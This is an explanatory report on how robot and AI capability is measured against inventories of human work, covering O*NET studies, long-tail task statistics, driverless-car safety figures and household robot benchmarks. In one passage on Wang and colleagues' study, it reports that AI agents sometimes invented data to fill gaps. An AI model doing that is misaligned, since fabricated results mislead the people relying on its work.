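Sakib and colleagues worked on a smaller scale but used videos of people doing the job. They collected the 169 O\*NET task statements for the seven largest construction occupations, excluding heavy machinery operators. They classified 137 tasks as physical and searched YouTube for instructional videos of them. The 30 videos they kept cover 59 of the physical tasks. A person labelled each stretch of video with the basic action, or "primitive", that it showed, such as "position an object" or "cut an object".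 The researchers labelled the 32 non-physical tasks from their text. This gave 41 primitives, 29 of them physical. Positioning and moving things with the arm accounted for 278 of the 643 labels in the videos.

The main gap is the 78 physical tasks, 57% of the total, that have no video. People film what they want to teach, so awkward or unpleasant jobs may be missing, and instructional videos probably leave out most mistakes. Counting labels also gives a two-second grab the same weight as a long stretch of painting. Still, this is the only one of the three studies that records how workers move, which robot designers need to know.

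Sakib and colleagues also programmed a robot arm to position a power screwdriver, put a hammer in a box, hammer a nail and brush objects aside. Each activity illustrates a different primitive, but crediting the arm with four of the 29 physical primitives, or 14%, would overstate its abilities. The movements were scripted, and hammering one nail is very different from chipping out old mortar with a chisel, which falls under the same primitive. The researchers present the demonstrations only as initial evidence that a robot can carry out such actions.

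### Five skills and 71.9% of tasks

Other researchers instead group many tasks under a few broad skills. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with people on computer work in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They selected 2,131 tasks from O\*NET in 287 occupations that involve using a computer, and labelled the skills each task requires. Five skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) cover 71.9% of the tasks. They then tested these skills with 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page.

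This is a sensible way to choose a small number of tests. The 71.9% is the share of tasks that the five skills reach, and it would be the same if the agents had failed every test, so it does not show how many tasks the agents can do. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and the agents sometimes invented data to fill gaps. Wang and colleagues also picked skills that seemed feasible to automate and left out communication and decision-making. If the 71.9% is a share of the 2,131 tasks, each of the 16 tests represents about 96 tasks on average.

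Many of those tasks also need skills that the test did not cover. For example, a human resources manager who analyses staff data to find the causes of personnel problems also needs some knowledge of the people involved. This figure includes any task that needs at least one tested skill, but a fair claim of coverage would require the test to cover every skill the task needs.

The same reasoning would overstate robots' abilities even more, because nearly all physical work involves a few common movements. All five tasks in the invented household involve picking something up, so a robot that could pick things up would "reach" 100% of the list, by count and by time, including lifting the frail person out of bed.

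### Family trees of activities

Broad skills and fine steps are both useful if someone records how they connect. In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. Cai and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built one for work. They used a language model to split O\*NET's entries into verb-object pairs, so that "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became acquiring supplies, distributing supplies and storing supplies. This produced 40,825 pairs, of which 15,989 were distinct. Merging the duplicates removes one source of inflated scores, because a robot that can store supplies gets credit for that activity only once, however many occupations list it.

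They then arranged these activities in a tree, using a dictionary database of word meanings followed by a good deal of human editing. General activities are at the top, and specific ones are usually about nine levels down. Under a rule that Cai and colleagues call inheritance, a property of a general activity also applies to the specific ones below it unless someone records an exception. For example, if AI can write, it can probably write reports and emails, though it may be a poor choice for a deeply personal love letter.

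Of the 20.8 million robots placed in the tree to show where people already use them, 76.7% clean floors. None of the robots or software classified in the tree dresses anyone. If a robot learned to, the tree would list its possible uses: dressing patients, children, shop mannequins and corpses.

This example also shows the risk of inheritance. A company might demonstrate its robot on a mannequin, claim the general skill of dressing, and let the tree pass that claim down to dressing children. A mannequin doesn't wriggle or get its arm caught in a sleeve. Cai and colleagues call inheritance a hypothesis and haven't yet tested it. For robots, it seems safer to let failures pass down the tree but require a separate test before any success does. The ontology also lacks the order of steps and the dependencies between them, so nobody can use the tree to work out how often a chain of steps will succeed.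 Cai and colleagues plan to add both.

### Scoring at two levels

A tester has to choose a level of detail, but can show how much the choice matters. One defensible method is to score the robot at two levels that someone other than the robot's maker has fixed before the trials. The upper level could be O\*NET's tasks and the activities in a time-use diary, where the robot gets credit only for finishing. The lower level could be the steps within them, where it gets credit for each step it can do. The weights of a task's steps have to add up to the weight of the task, so that splitting it doesn't increase its importance.

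In the household, the upper figure is 34% and the lower one 72%. The 38-percentage-point gap is the share of cooking time for which the robot is useful but someone else has to finish the meal. A robot that completed everything it started would have no gap.

The tester should also publish the mapping, which records which trial earned credit for which entry and who decided, because it can change the score a lot. Figure's three chores fall under two diary categories, indoor cleaning and laundry, and full credit for both comes to 25% of the time Americans spend on household activities. If beds and toys took five of the 20 minutes of cleaning and folding took three of the 10 minutes of laundry (an invented split), crediting only those minutes would give 7%. Both percentages assume a robot that never fails.

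The report should give the difference between the scores at the two levels next to the headline figure, because the choice of level can change which robot looks better. The household's robot can complete tasks totalling 22 minutes of work, and without its chopping and stirring it would score 34% at both levels. A rival that could do half of every task but finish none would score zero at the upper level and 50% at the lower. The rival would be more useful to someone who works alongside it, while the household's robot would better suit a family that wants to go out and come home to finished chores.

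## Rare tasks and the long tail

Besides the five tasks that the invented household does every day, a real household unblocks drains, descales the kettle, resets the boiler and gets wasps out of the bathroom. Each of these jobs is rare, but there are so many of them that one or another comes up on most days. Such tasks form the long tail, and together they make up a sizeable part of activity.

### Rare kinds of task and rare versions of common ones

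Bleeding a radiator is a rare kind of task. Loading a dishwasher that has an odd latch, or washing up when there is broken glass in the sink, is a rare version of an everyday task.

Inventories can include rare kinds of task. O\*NET's frequency scale has a step for tasks that workers do yearly or less, and the American activity lexicon has phrases for burst pipes and kitchen fires, even though a one-day diary rarely records either. But neither source shows rare versions of common tasks. If someone cleaning the kitchen finds glass in the sink, puts on gloves, picks out the pieces and wraps them in newspaper, the diary records only a slightly longer kitchen clean-up. A robot credited with kitchen clean-up would also be credited with handling the glass, even if nobody had tested it on that.

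A finer list could give the glass its own entry, but there would be too many versions to list. Ten latch designs, five ways of loading and four degrees of dirt give 200 versions of a dishwasher. Testing robots in a sample of real kitchens, as people leave them, is more practical. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain noted that Physical Intelligence's robots had cleaned up in unfamiliar homes, but that nobody had tested them on these variations in load and dirt.

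### A household with a thousand kinds of task

Suppose a household does 20 tasks a day from a list of 1,000 kinds, and each kind's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. The second most common kind comes up half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. The share of the kind at rank r is 1/r divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, which is about 7.49. The most common kind makes up 13% of occurrences and comes up two or three times a day, while the least common comes up about once a year.

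The 10 most common kinds of task make up 39% of occurrences, and the 100 most common make up 69%. A robot that can do only those 100 kinds therefore has a 69% chance of managing any given task. If the tasks are independent, its chance of getting through a day of 20 tasks without help is 0.693²⁰, or about 0.00065, which is about one day in 1,500.

| Kinds of task the robot can do | Share of occurrences | Calls for help on an average day | Days without a call for help |
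|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 6.1 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 200 | 79% | 4.3 | 1 in 126 |
| 400 | 88% | 2.4 | 1 in 14 |
| 800 | 97% | 0.6 | 55% |

A robot with high coverage can therefore still need help constantly, because coverage is measured per task and a person does many tasks a day. Each of the 500 rarest kinds of task comes up only once every six to twelve months, but together they come up nearly twice a day in the household. Each doubling of the number of kinds the robot can do adds only about nine percentage points of coverage.

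The less help a robot needs, the more homes one remote operator could look after. If each call takes five minutes, a robot with 69% coverage needs about half an hour of attention a day, so an operator on an eight-hour shift could serve about 15 homes. At 99% coverage, which requires the robot to handle 928 of the 1,000 kinds of task, the same operator could serve 480.

Rare versions of tasks add to these calls for help. A robot that could do all 1,000 kinds of task but failed whenever something was odd, say 2% of the time, would still need help on a third of days.

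The table assumes the one-over-rank pattern. Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates for American labour are less concentrated, though they describe a whole economy, and a single home may be more repetitive. The table also assumes that tasks occur independently. Unusual tasks probably cluster, for instance on the day a family moves house, so a real robot would have more trouble-free days than the table shows and some much worse ones, with the same average number of calls.

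### Estimating what a log has missed

A company could log everything that people ask a home robot to do, but the log would not contain the kinds of request that nobody has made yet. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate these while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

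This works because any entry in the log can stand in for a new request, with the remaining entries as the earlier ones. It has no match among them only if it is the sole example of its kind, called a singleton. The share of entries that are singletons therefore estimates how often a new request is unlike all the earlier ones.

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 household requests, 180 are of a kind that appears only once, so the next request has about an 18% chance of being a new kind. A household making 20 requests a day would fill the log in 50 days. Even a robot that had mastered everything in it would then get three or four unfamiliar requests a day.

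The one-over-rank household gives a similar result. In its first 1,000 tasks, about 210 kinds of task would appear exactly once, and only about a third of the 1,000 kinds would appear at all. After 500 days, the next task would have just under a 2% chance of being a new kind, so a new kind would still appear about every three days.

The estimate depends on what counts as one kind of request. Splitting "fold clothes" into shirts, trousers and socks will probably increase the number of singletons. The estimate also assumes that future requests resemble past ones, which stops being true when, for example, a household has a baby. People soon stop asking for things a robot has refused to do, so a log can seem complete because its users have given up. The estimate also does not show which requests are missing or whether any of them are dangerous.

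Surveys also distort the tail by misestimating how often rare activities occur. Suppose people do some activity on one day in 20,000. In a year's 6,100 time-use diaries, there is a 74% chance that nobody reports it, and it gets a weight of zero. If one person does report it, its estimated frequency is one in 6,100, more than three times too high. These errors cancel out across many rare activities, so the total time in the tail comes out about right, but how that time is divided among activities is mostly due to chance. Even combining ten years of diaries would yield only about three cases. The catch-all codes have a similar effect because they record the minutes without the details of what people did. A cautious tester would give the robot no credit for those minutes.

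### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a robot's failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, statisticians can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts at a task therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the total to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. The robot also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A robot that fails once in 2,000 attempts would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time.

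Few published robot trials are this large. Figure ran 140 trials of each chore in its 30 homes, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 2%. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which a DYNA Robotics machine folded more than 850 napkins without human help, 99.4% of them properly. By the rule of three, the machine would need help with fewer than about one napkin in 280. But the run was a single session with one kind of item, so the bound does not apply to shirts or to another laundry.

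Running 3,000 failure-free trials for each of 1,000 kinds of household task would take three million trials. At ten minutes a trial, 100 robots working 20 hours a day would need about eight months. Waiting for the rarest tasks to come up naturally would take far more robots, because a task that arises once a year in each home would require 3,000 homes to produce 3,000 trials in a year. The International Federation of Robotics recorded roughly 7,000 humanoids in industrial and professional use in 2025, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026). A tester would have to stage the rare tasks, and would probably leave out odd versions that nobody had thought of.

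### Combining trials of different tasks

Testers can reduce the number of trials by pooling the results for several tasks. If a robot completes 300 trials of each of ten tasks without a failure, testers can conclude from the 3,000 trials that its average failure rate is below 0.1%, but the bound for any one task is still 1%. If the robot never fails at nine of the tasks and fails at the tenth once in 200 attempts, there is a 22% chance that the tester sees no failures and reports the pooled figure.

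The pooled figure is valid only for someone who uses the robot for all ten tasks equally often. A household that used it for the weak task half the time would see a failure rate of 0.25%, two and a half times the reported limit. Figure's combined success rate of 56% has the same limitation because it comes from equal numbers of trials of three chores. In a home where 80% of requests were for tidying toys, the robot would succeed about 45% of the time.

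Pooling trials across tasks makes sense when the tasks appear in the same proportions as in actual use. It also helps when tasks fail for the same reason, such as a gripper that slips on anything wet, because a trial of one task is then evidence about the others.

### Driverless cars

Driving has only a few entries in either inventory, so nearly all of its long tail consists of rare versions of those tasks, such as encountering a cyclist without lights or a car on the wrong side of the road. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven far enough to measure how its cars handle these rare situations.

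Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in three steps:

1. It counts crashes during miles driven with nobody at the wheel, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes police crash records and traffic figures for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that police never hear about.
3. It reweights the human rate so that each part of a city counts in proportion to how much Waymo drives there.

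This is the same calculation as coverage, with miles as the weights. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and 2.03 in Phoenix. The simple average across the five cities is 4.33, and the average weighted by Waymo's mileage is 3.91. Waymo's rate is 0.71, which is 82% lower than the weighted average. Over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, its cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 50.

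The evidence took more than three years to build up. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for police records in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers on these streets have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.3 million miles, so a million miles could show almost nothing about serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, summarises two later papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The second, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles, enough to analyse eleven types of crash separately. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total as 170.7 million miles by December 2025. By the end of June 2026 the total was more than 270 million, and Waymo put the reduction in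 serious-injury crashes at 95%.

Waymo's figures for single cities show why the mileage matters. It has had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its website gives a 100% reduction for all three. The rule of three gives a different picture:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's highest plausible rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
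|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 7.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show by itself that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in this respect. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) also reports that human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 crashes over the distance Waymo's cars covered in Atlanta. A typical human driver would have a 30% chance of avoiding a crash over that distance.

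Tesla has made a similar claim with much less mileage. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief cited more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents". If "notable" means that someone was hurt, the true rate could be as high as 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human average on the streets where Waymo drives. Human drivers would average about 1.5 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 23% of the time, so the record is consistent with either a very safe car or an ordinary one.

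Comparing rates of fatal crashes requires far more driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A company would need between 214 and 273 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars have a lower rate. Waymo has only recently driven that far, and the national rate includes motorways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

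Waymo's totals also hide differences between types of crash. Crashes in which an airbag went off were 82% rarer than for human drivers. The reduction was 95% for collisions between vehicles at intersections (11 crashes instead of 206) but only 42% for rear-end collisions (28 instead of 48). There were eight head-on crashes instead of 11, a difference that could still be due to chance even after 220 million miles.

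Waymo produces these comparisons itself, but outside evidence supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. The institute could not do the same for other companies, because only Waymo's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage and can include every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator. But the mix does not show how often a company's cars crash.

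### How often working robots need a person

Delivery robots have some of the best recent figures. In Seoul, robots from the Korean delivery platform Baemin cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). The service started in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which travel over 7,000 kilometres a month within about 2.5 kilometres of one store.

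Measuring autonomy by distance understates how often robots need help, because a robot stuck at a kerb may need only a few metres of it. The remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres a month. If each intervention covered 20 metres, the robots would need 2,800 a month, or one every 2.5 kilometres. The average distance between interventions is a better measure, and *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports it for walking robots that survey trees. Most interventions in that project lasted under 20 seconds or covered less than five metres. At five metres each, the Seoul robots would need help about every 600 metres.

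The improvement of the Seoul robots over time is clearer than their current level of performance. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original figure, and that one operator now supervises more than 20 robots instead of two or three. Rojas adds that Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, cut its interventions by a third with a new model.

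Operators' logs may not record all the help robots get. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork in which staff quietly followed supposedly autonomous delivery robots along their routes, while shop workers loaded them and checked a separate app. The paper also mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot.

Remote staff advise Waymo's cars on request, and the software can accept or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. Even if all 70 were busy every minute, they would average about 1.8 minutes per ride. The true figure is presumably lower, but Waymo has not disclosed it. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to its 2026 report *Remote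 Back Seat Operators*. The report also cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, so asking for help does not always make a robot safer.

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, and the figure may be as high as 99.9%. The difference affects staffing. If a robot picked 300 items an hour (an invented rate) and every failure needed a person, it would need help three times an hour at 99% and about once every three hours at 99.9%. Some robots also need routine help. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

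Few general-purpose robots work in homes, so comparable figures for them are scarce. Figure's trial gives a rough idea of the starting point. At its failure rate, a household that made 20 requests a day, all for the three chores, would see about nine failures a day.

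## Robot benchmarks built from lists of human activities

Setting up rare tasks for real robots takes a lot of time and machinery. A simulator can run many copies of a kitchen at once, so several research groups test robots in virtual buildings. A few of these groups have taken their tasks from inventories of human activity.

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021) built *BEHAVIOR* from 100 household activities in the American Time Use Survey. They matched the mix of activities to the part of the survey that their simulator could represent, and set the activities in 15 virtual copies of real homes. People in virtual-reality headsets recorded 500 demonstrations for comparison. The learning algorithms of the time struggled with the activities. Researchers now call the benchmark BEHAVIOR-100 because the same Stanford group later built one ten times larger.

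### Collecting the activities

For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with 540 activities from the American, European and multinational time-use surveys. Such surveys favour frequent, lengthy activities, so the researchers added titles from WikiHow, which has more than 180,000 how-to articles. They then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 2,090 activities. At most 640 of these can have come from the time-use surveys or BEHAVIOR-100, so WikiHow supplied at least two-thirds.

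WikiHow adds some of the many uncommon activities, but unevenly. People look up jobs they don't know how to do, and the finished benchmark includes cleaning a saxophone, a longboard and a lobster. WikiHow titles don't show how often people do each job. Only the names of the time-use activities went onto the list, without the minutes people spend on them.

The researchers removed activities for seven reasons:

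| Reason for removal | Example |
|---|---|
| The simulator lacks the physics or chemistry | Steaming clothes, making soap |
| The activity consists of using or making media | Reading a book |
| It takes more than a day | Drying seeds overnight |
| It needs senses other than sight | Sweetening food |
| The arrangement of objects is too fine to describe | Setting up a nativity scene |
| It depends on a particular brand | Spraying Windex |
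| It involves other people or live animals | Asking for a raise |

The last reason excludes the most housework. Caring for and helping other people takes up about a fifth of the unpaid time that Americans could hand over to someone else, and most of that time involves the person being cared for. In the invented household, lifting the frail person got half of all the points for wanted help, but it would not have been on the BEHAVIOR-1K list.

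Activities that stayed on the list often became easier in the simulator. By default, food splits into two halves once a blade presses on it with more than 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Fruit turns into a smoothie when the blender is on, and dough turns into a pie when the oven is hot enough. Cooking therefore mostly consists of fetching things, putting them in the right place and pressing buttons.

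### Wanted instead of frequent

Li and colleagues then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each activity for them. The 1,461 respondents rated activities in batches of 50, and each activity received 50 ratings. The activities' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with a mean of 5.16. Scrubbing the bathroom floor scored near the top and playing games near the bottom.

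The final thousand consists of the 909 activities with the highest scores and 91 from BEHAVIOR-100. Nearly half the list made it in, so the lowest of the 909 scores was probably only a little over 5 out of 10. Chance also affected which activities near the cutoff got in, since an average of 50 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.4 if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points.

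The larger problem is that people's wish for help with an activity doesn't show how much time they spend on it. Someone who has never owned a saxophone may like the idea of a robot cleaning one. Once selected, every activity counts the same, whatever its score. The list has around 200 cleaning activities and more than 200 cooking ones, although Americans spend considerably longer preparing food than cleaning indoors. The BEHAVIOR-1K website describes the thousand as activities "that people actually spend time on and want help with". The survey supports the claim that people want help, at least for the activities with higher scores, but not the claim that they spend time on them.

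Women made up 43% of the respondents, but do about 60% of the household activities recorded in the American diary. Only 6% of respondents reported a disability. Li and colleagues acknowledge these biases and suggest surveying disabled and elderly people separately.

### Cleaning the bottom of an iron

Annotators without programming experience wrote a definition of each activity in a formal language, BDDL (the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language). Each definition lists the objects, the starting conditions and the conditions that must hold at the end. The definition of "clean the bottom of an iron" is one of the shortest.

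The robot starts in a utility room with an ironing board. The board holds a newspaper and an iron that is switched on and covered in tarnish. A piece of emery paper is on the worktop. The only goal condition is that tarnish no longer covers the iron.

The simulator, OmniGibson, turns this into a scene by choosing a suitable room and positions for the objects. It can generate any number of versions, for example with the iron at either end of the board. It represents tarnish as small particles, and its rules allow only emery paper or a whetstone to remove them. By default, an object counts as covered if it has at least 50 particles, so the robot can leave up to 49 and still succeed.

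A person asked to clean an iron would also switch it off and stand it upright, but the task definition requires neither. A robot could leave the clean iron face down on the newspaper with the power on and still get full marks. The goal also doesn't include avoiding scratches, though emery paper would ruin a non-stick iron.

Some definitions are stranger. The goal of "clean your laundry room" requires a dryer free of dust and a washing machine free of mould and full of vinegar, but does not include the floor. (By default, "full" means at least half full.) Experienced annotators who checked the definitions gave them average scores of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, so most are presumably more sensible. But the benchmark has only one definition per activity, where BEHAVIOR-100 had two, so the laundry room goal reflects only one annotator's idea of clean.

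### Fifty scenes and three activities

The activities take place in 50 virtual scenes. Of the 23 home scenes, five are copies of other houses in the set with a garden added, and two are floors of the same building. The other 27 scenes are offices, restaurants, schools, grocery stores, hotels and large halls. There is no hospital ward, factory or building site. The team bought many of the scenes from online marketplaces. Some restaurants came without a kitchen, so designers attached one from another model, and these kitchens are probably tidier than ones people have cooked in.

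Li and colleagues tested robots on three of the 1,000 activities: putting decorations in a drawer, throwing away bottles and cups, and wiping a table. An algorithm that controlled the robot's joints directly never succeeded. A second algorithm chose from ready-made actions such as "pick" and "wipe", and succeeded in 42% to 77% of attempts, depending on the activity. The setup made this easier, because objects stuck to the gripper once all the fingers touched them and the robot jumped straight to the end of each movement. With realistic grasping, the second algorithm's success rate fell to zero on all three activities.

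The researchers also tested the bottles and cups task on a real robot, in an apartment that they had copied into the simulator. The success rate was about 40% in simulation. The real robot succeeded in 22% of runs when a person chose each action, and in none of 26 runs when the trained policy chose.

### The BEHAVIOR challenge

Results have improved greatly since then, mostly through an annual competition. The 2025 edition used 50 of the activities and supplied 10,000 demonstrations by human operators, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events* page. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 activities in seven scenes. Competitors now attempt 10% of the benchmark's activities, up from 0.3%.

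The organisers rank entries by Q-score, the share of an activity's goal conditions that hold at the end of an attempt. They average this score over attempts and then over activities, so each activity has equal weight.

| System | Activities | Q-score | Finished completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | 0.260 | |
| Same team's trained model, 2026 | the same 50 | 0.371 | |
| A²-MEAS, 2026 | the same 50 | 0.619 | 41.4% |
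| Same team's full entry, ninth place, 2026 | 100 | 0.446 | 27.3% |

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for the 2025 winner and its successor, and *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports those for A²-MEAS. The sets of test attempts may differ, but the best Q-score on these 50 activities has probably more than doubled in a year, even though the organisers cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. The 2025 runner-up, *Openpi Comet* (2025), reported 0.345 on its own validation runs, which shows how much the choice of test runs can matter.

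Partial credit makes Q-scores hard to interpret as ability. A²-MEAS scored 0.700 both for tidying a bathroom and for cooking a frozen pie, but it finished the bathroom in two attempts out of ten and the pie in seven. The second-placed entry of 2026, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), scored 0.900 for putting away toys in one of its test settings but finished the job 40% of the time. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* page recommends the Q-score as a smoother way to compare policies than the success rate. That is a good reason to rank policies by Q-score, though a household would care more about the success rate.

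Larchenko and colleagues used two kinds of controller. The first was a single trained model that could attempt all 100 activities. It used a learned code for each activity instead of reading instructions, so it can't be asked to do an activity outside those 100. For 14 activities, the team used the language model GPT-6 Astra, which looked at the scene and moved the robot through software tools after practising on training scenes. On those 14, Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the trained model.

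The trained model scored 0.371 on the 50 older activities and 0.392 on all 100, which implies about 0.413 on the 50 new ones. The new activities were slightly easier for it, so the organisers' choice of activities raised its overall score.

A hundred activities would be enough to estimate the average score on all 1,000 if the organisers drew them at random. If scores varied between activities with a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.06. If the organisers instead favoured activities that are easy to demonstrate by remote control, for example, adding more activities would do little to correct the bias.

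### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

The humanoid benchmark that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, gives language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Artificial Analysis designed the ten tasks itself and grouped them by skill:

- reasoning: playing a melody on a toy piano, making a winning chess move, adding on an abacus
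- picking and placing: putting a box on a shelf, a dish in a dishwasher and laundry in a washing machine
- assembly and tools: fitting a part onto a moving cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants
- mobility: walking to a goal without disturbing a package

A complete success scores 100, and partial progress earns partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Out of 100 scored attempts each, they fully succeeded in 61, 43 and 41. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain Astra's lead, but it could easily explain the gap between the other two.

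The ten tasks fit the inventories poorly. Nobody pays another person to solve a chess puzzle or play a toy piano on their behalf, so under the third-person rule neither belongs in the denominator. An abacus has no obvious place in a modern job either. Astra scored perfectly on the piano and abacus tasks, and its average over the other eight is about 64.

The models did worst on the chores that appear in the diary. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the machine. Americans spend about 19 minutes a day on kitchen clean-up and laundry together, so a time-weighted score would count these failures heavily and the piano task not at all.

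Even a perfect result on one task is limited evidence, because ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

### Sixteen jobs from O\*NET

Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, draws its tasks from human occupations. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that the research team began with O\*NET and Anthropic's study of what work robots can do, and assessed how feasible each task was for a robot, which left 5,070 candidate tasks. The team then used staff handbooks, recipes, equipment manuals and videos of workers to expand brief job descriptions into detailed requirements.

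The public release shows ten workplace scenes. The first round of tests used eight of them and 16 complete workflows, such as making a latte, making milk tea and scanning goods at a till. The model receives roughly the information a new employee would, without step-by-step instructions. The simulator checks the result, so a drink has to match the recipe and a scanned item has to appear in the right transaction. The team included a workflow only after a reference program with access to the simulator's internal data had completed it, which proves that the task is possible.

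Nine models attempted 16 workflows once in each of two modes. In the first, the model controlled a simulated two-armed mobile robot within its joint limits, and all nine models failed every workflow. In the easier mode, the model moved two free-floating grippers and a camera, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows (31%), Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. The failures in the first mode therefore reflect the difficulty of controlling the robot's body as well as of planning the work. Fable's successes were slow, as it took about five hours per workflow on average.

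The team also split the 16 workflows into 80 steps, an average of five each, and tested each step from a correct starting point. Opus 5.5 completed 49% of the steps. If failures were independent, it would finish about 3% of the workflows, but it finished two of the 16 (12.5%), perhaps because the easy steps are concentrated in a few workflows. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen4-Max each completed more than a fifth of the steps but none of the workflows.

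Robots' Last Exam gives better evidence than BEHAVIOR-1K did that simulated results carry over to real robots. It ran the same control program in simulation and on a real two-armed robot for three short tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. The real robot succeeded 85.6% of the time, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. The tasks test three kinds of physics, but all are shorter than making a latte.

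The choice of workflows is harder to defend. Sina Tech's account gives no rule for narrowing 5,070 candidates to 16, and drinks and tills are a small part of physical work. The 5,070 also include only tasks the team judged feasible for robots, so a high score would overstate how much of all physical work robots can do.

### How GDPval sampled knowledge work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI on office work, and the steps from inventory to test are much clearer. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it used government employment and wage data to select up to five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. It classified an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by O\*NET's ratings, involve no physical work. This produced 44 occupations. Experienced professionals then wrote 30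 tasks for each, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320.

Anyone can repeat the first steps with the same data, change the 60% threshold, or look up which occupations just missed the list. The last step is weaker because professionals chose which of their tasks to contribute and may have preferred those with a neat finished product. GDPval therefore documents its sample of occupations better than its sample of tasks. Another computer-based test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, 2026), defines its industries with reference to O\*NET and the government's occupational classification. Robots' Last Exam follows that test's protocol and borrows GDPval's idea of judging finished work, but has no comparable rule for choosing occupations.

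### Coverage claims and rankings

A ranking requires only that every system attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. AA-Robotics-Sim meets that requirement, and so does the BEHAVIOR challenge when the organisers rerun the top entries on hidden test scenes. Robots' Last Exam can't rank models in its robot mode because all nine are tied at zero. Even in the easier mode, a difference of five completed workflows against two could well be luck, because each workflow was attempted only once.

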